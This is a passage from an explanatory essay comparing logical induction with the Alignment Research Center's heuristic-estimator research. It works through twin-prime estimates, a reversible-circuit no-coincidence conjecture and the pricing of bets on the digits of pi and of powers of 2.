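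A reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* objected that long-run results seemed the wrong thing to study, because what matters is whether a fixed system behaves reasonably. The same objection applies to logical induction. The reviewer gave the example of Q-learning, a method for learning from rewards that systematically overestimates how good its situation is. A later version, double Q-learning, corrected this fault and performed better. Soares agreed that such research was worthwhile but expected other people to do it anyway. That gives MIRI a reason to work on something else, but it doesn't make long-run guarantees more useful to someone with a fixed system.

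In 2026 Mercier and colleagues wrote that they were still unsure how to define a computable probability that, in some sense, learns logically. They want something between full logical omniscience and complete ignorance of how sentences relate. As a starting point, they suggest requiring only that a reasoner who has learned A, and has learned that A implies B, be certain of B. They cite Hacking, Garber and Pettigrew but not logical induction. The omission is surprising because logical induction's computable daily prices provide much of what they want.

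Mercier and colleagues might still reject logical induction. They accept that scientists rely on statistical methods whose guarantees concern very large samples, but sensible scientists do so only when the errors shrink reasonably fast. Nobody can compute how fast the errors of a logical inductor shrink across all sentences. Their omission of logical induction is evidence that it had not reached everyone working on the problem, not that they had considered and rejected it.

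### Estimates that respond to arguments

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, have pursued a different formal answer. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) look for a "heuristic estimator", an algorithm that would take a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it and return a best guess. The arguments need not be proofs. The estimator would treat two things as independent unless it had a reason to think they were related, and would revise its guess when someone pointed out a connection.

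Twin primes show how such reasoning works. A number n near 10^100 has about a 1 in 230 chance of being prime, and so does n + 2. If the two were independent, both would be prime about once in 53,000 cases. Further arguments change this estimate:

1. If n is odd, so is n + 2. Both are odd half the time, instead of a quarter of the time, which doubles the estimate to about 1 in 26,500.
2. Neither number is divisible by 3 in one case out of three, whereas independence would give four out of nine. This multiplies the estimate by 3/4, giving about 1 in 35,300.
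3. The same reasoning for 5 multiplies it by 15/16, giving about 1 in 37,700.
4. After similar corrections for all the larger primes, the estimate settles at about 1 in 40,000.

None of these steps proves that any twin primes exist near 10^100, but each gives a reason for a particular change in the estimate. A logical inductor may arrive at the same number after processing many similar cases, but the logical induction criterion doesn't require reasons for that number. The criterion also doesn't provide a way to input a single argument and have the inductor's estimate respond immediately.

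A later paper, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If its estimate is predictably too low by 3, it should already have added 3. The paper tries to formalize this principle and finds obstacles to some natural versions of it. Logical inductors satisfy a related condition in the long run, since today's price approaches today's expectation of the later price.

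In *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Neyman (2025) turns the idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits, such as one that takes 60 bits as input and returns 60 bits. About 1.1 trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the outputs behaved randomly, about one in a million of those inputs, or roughly a million in all, would produce outputs that also end in 20 zeros. If none do, the circuit should have some special structure that prevents it. The conjecture is that every such circuit has a reasonably short explanation that a fast program can check, while 99% of random circuits have none. Logical induction does not address whether surprising mathematical facts have short explanations.

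Logical induction has an exact criterion and an algorithm that provably meets it, but it guarantees nothing about any individual price. The 2022 and 2024 papers set out requirements for sensible estimates of single quantities, but they provide no general estimator that meets them all. Such an estimator would also have to deal with someone who shows it only arguments for one side, like the trolls that Demski described.

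A working estimator could price the ticket on the digit of pi today. Without a reason to favour any digit, it should treat them equally and charge $10. This comes close to the principle of indifference, which gives the wrong answer for the first digits of powers of 2, but an estimator could correct its prices when given an argument. The number 2^n begins with a 7 when the fractional part of n · log₁₀ 2 lies between about 0.845 and 0.903. These fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1 as n grows, so about 5.8% of them fall in that range. Given this argument, the estimator should lower its price for a ticket that pays $100 on a 7 from about $11 to $5.80, even if it has no data on other powers of 2.
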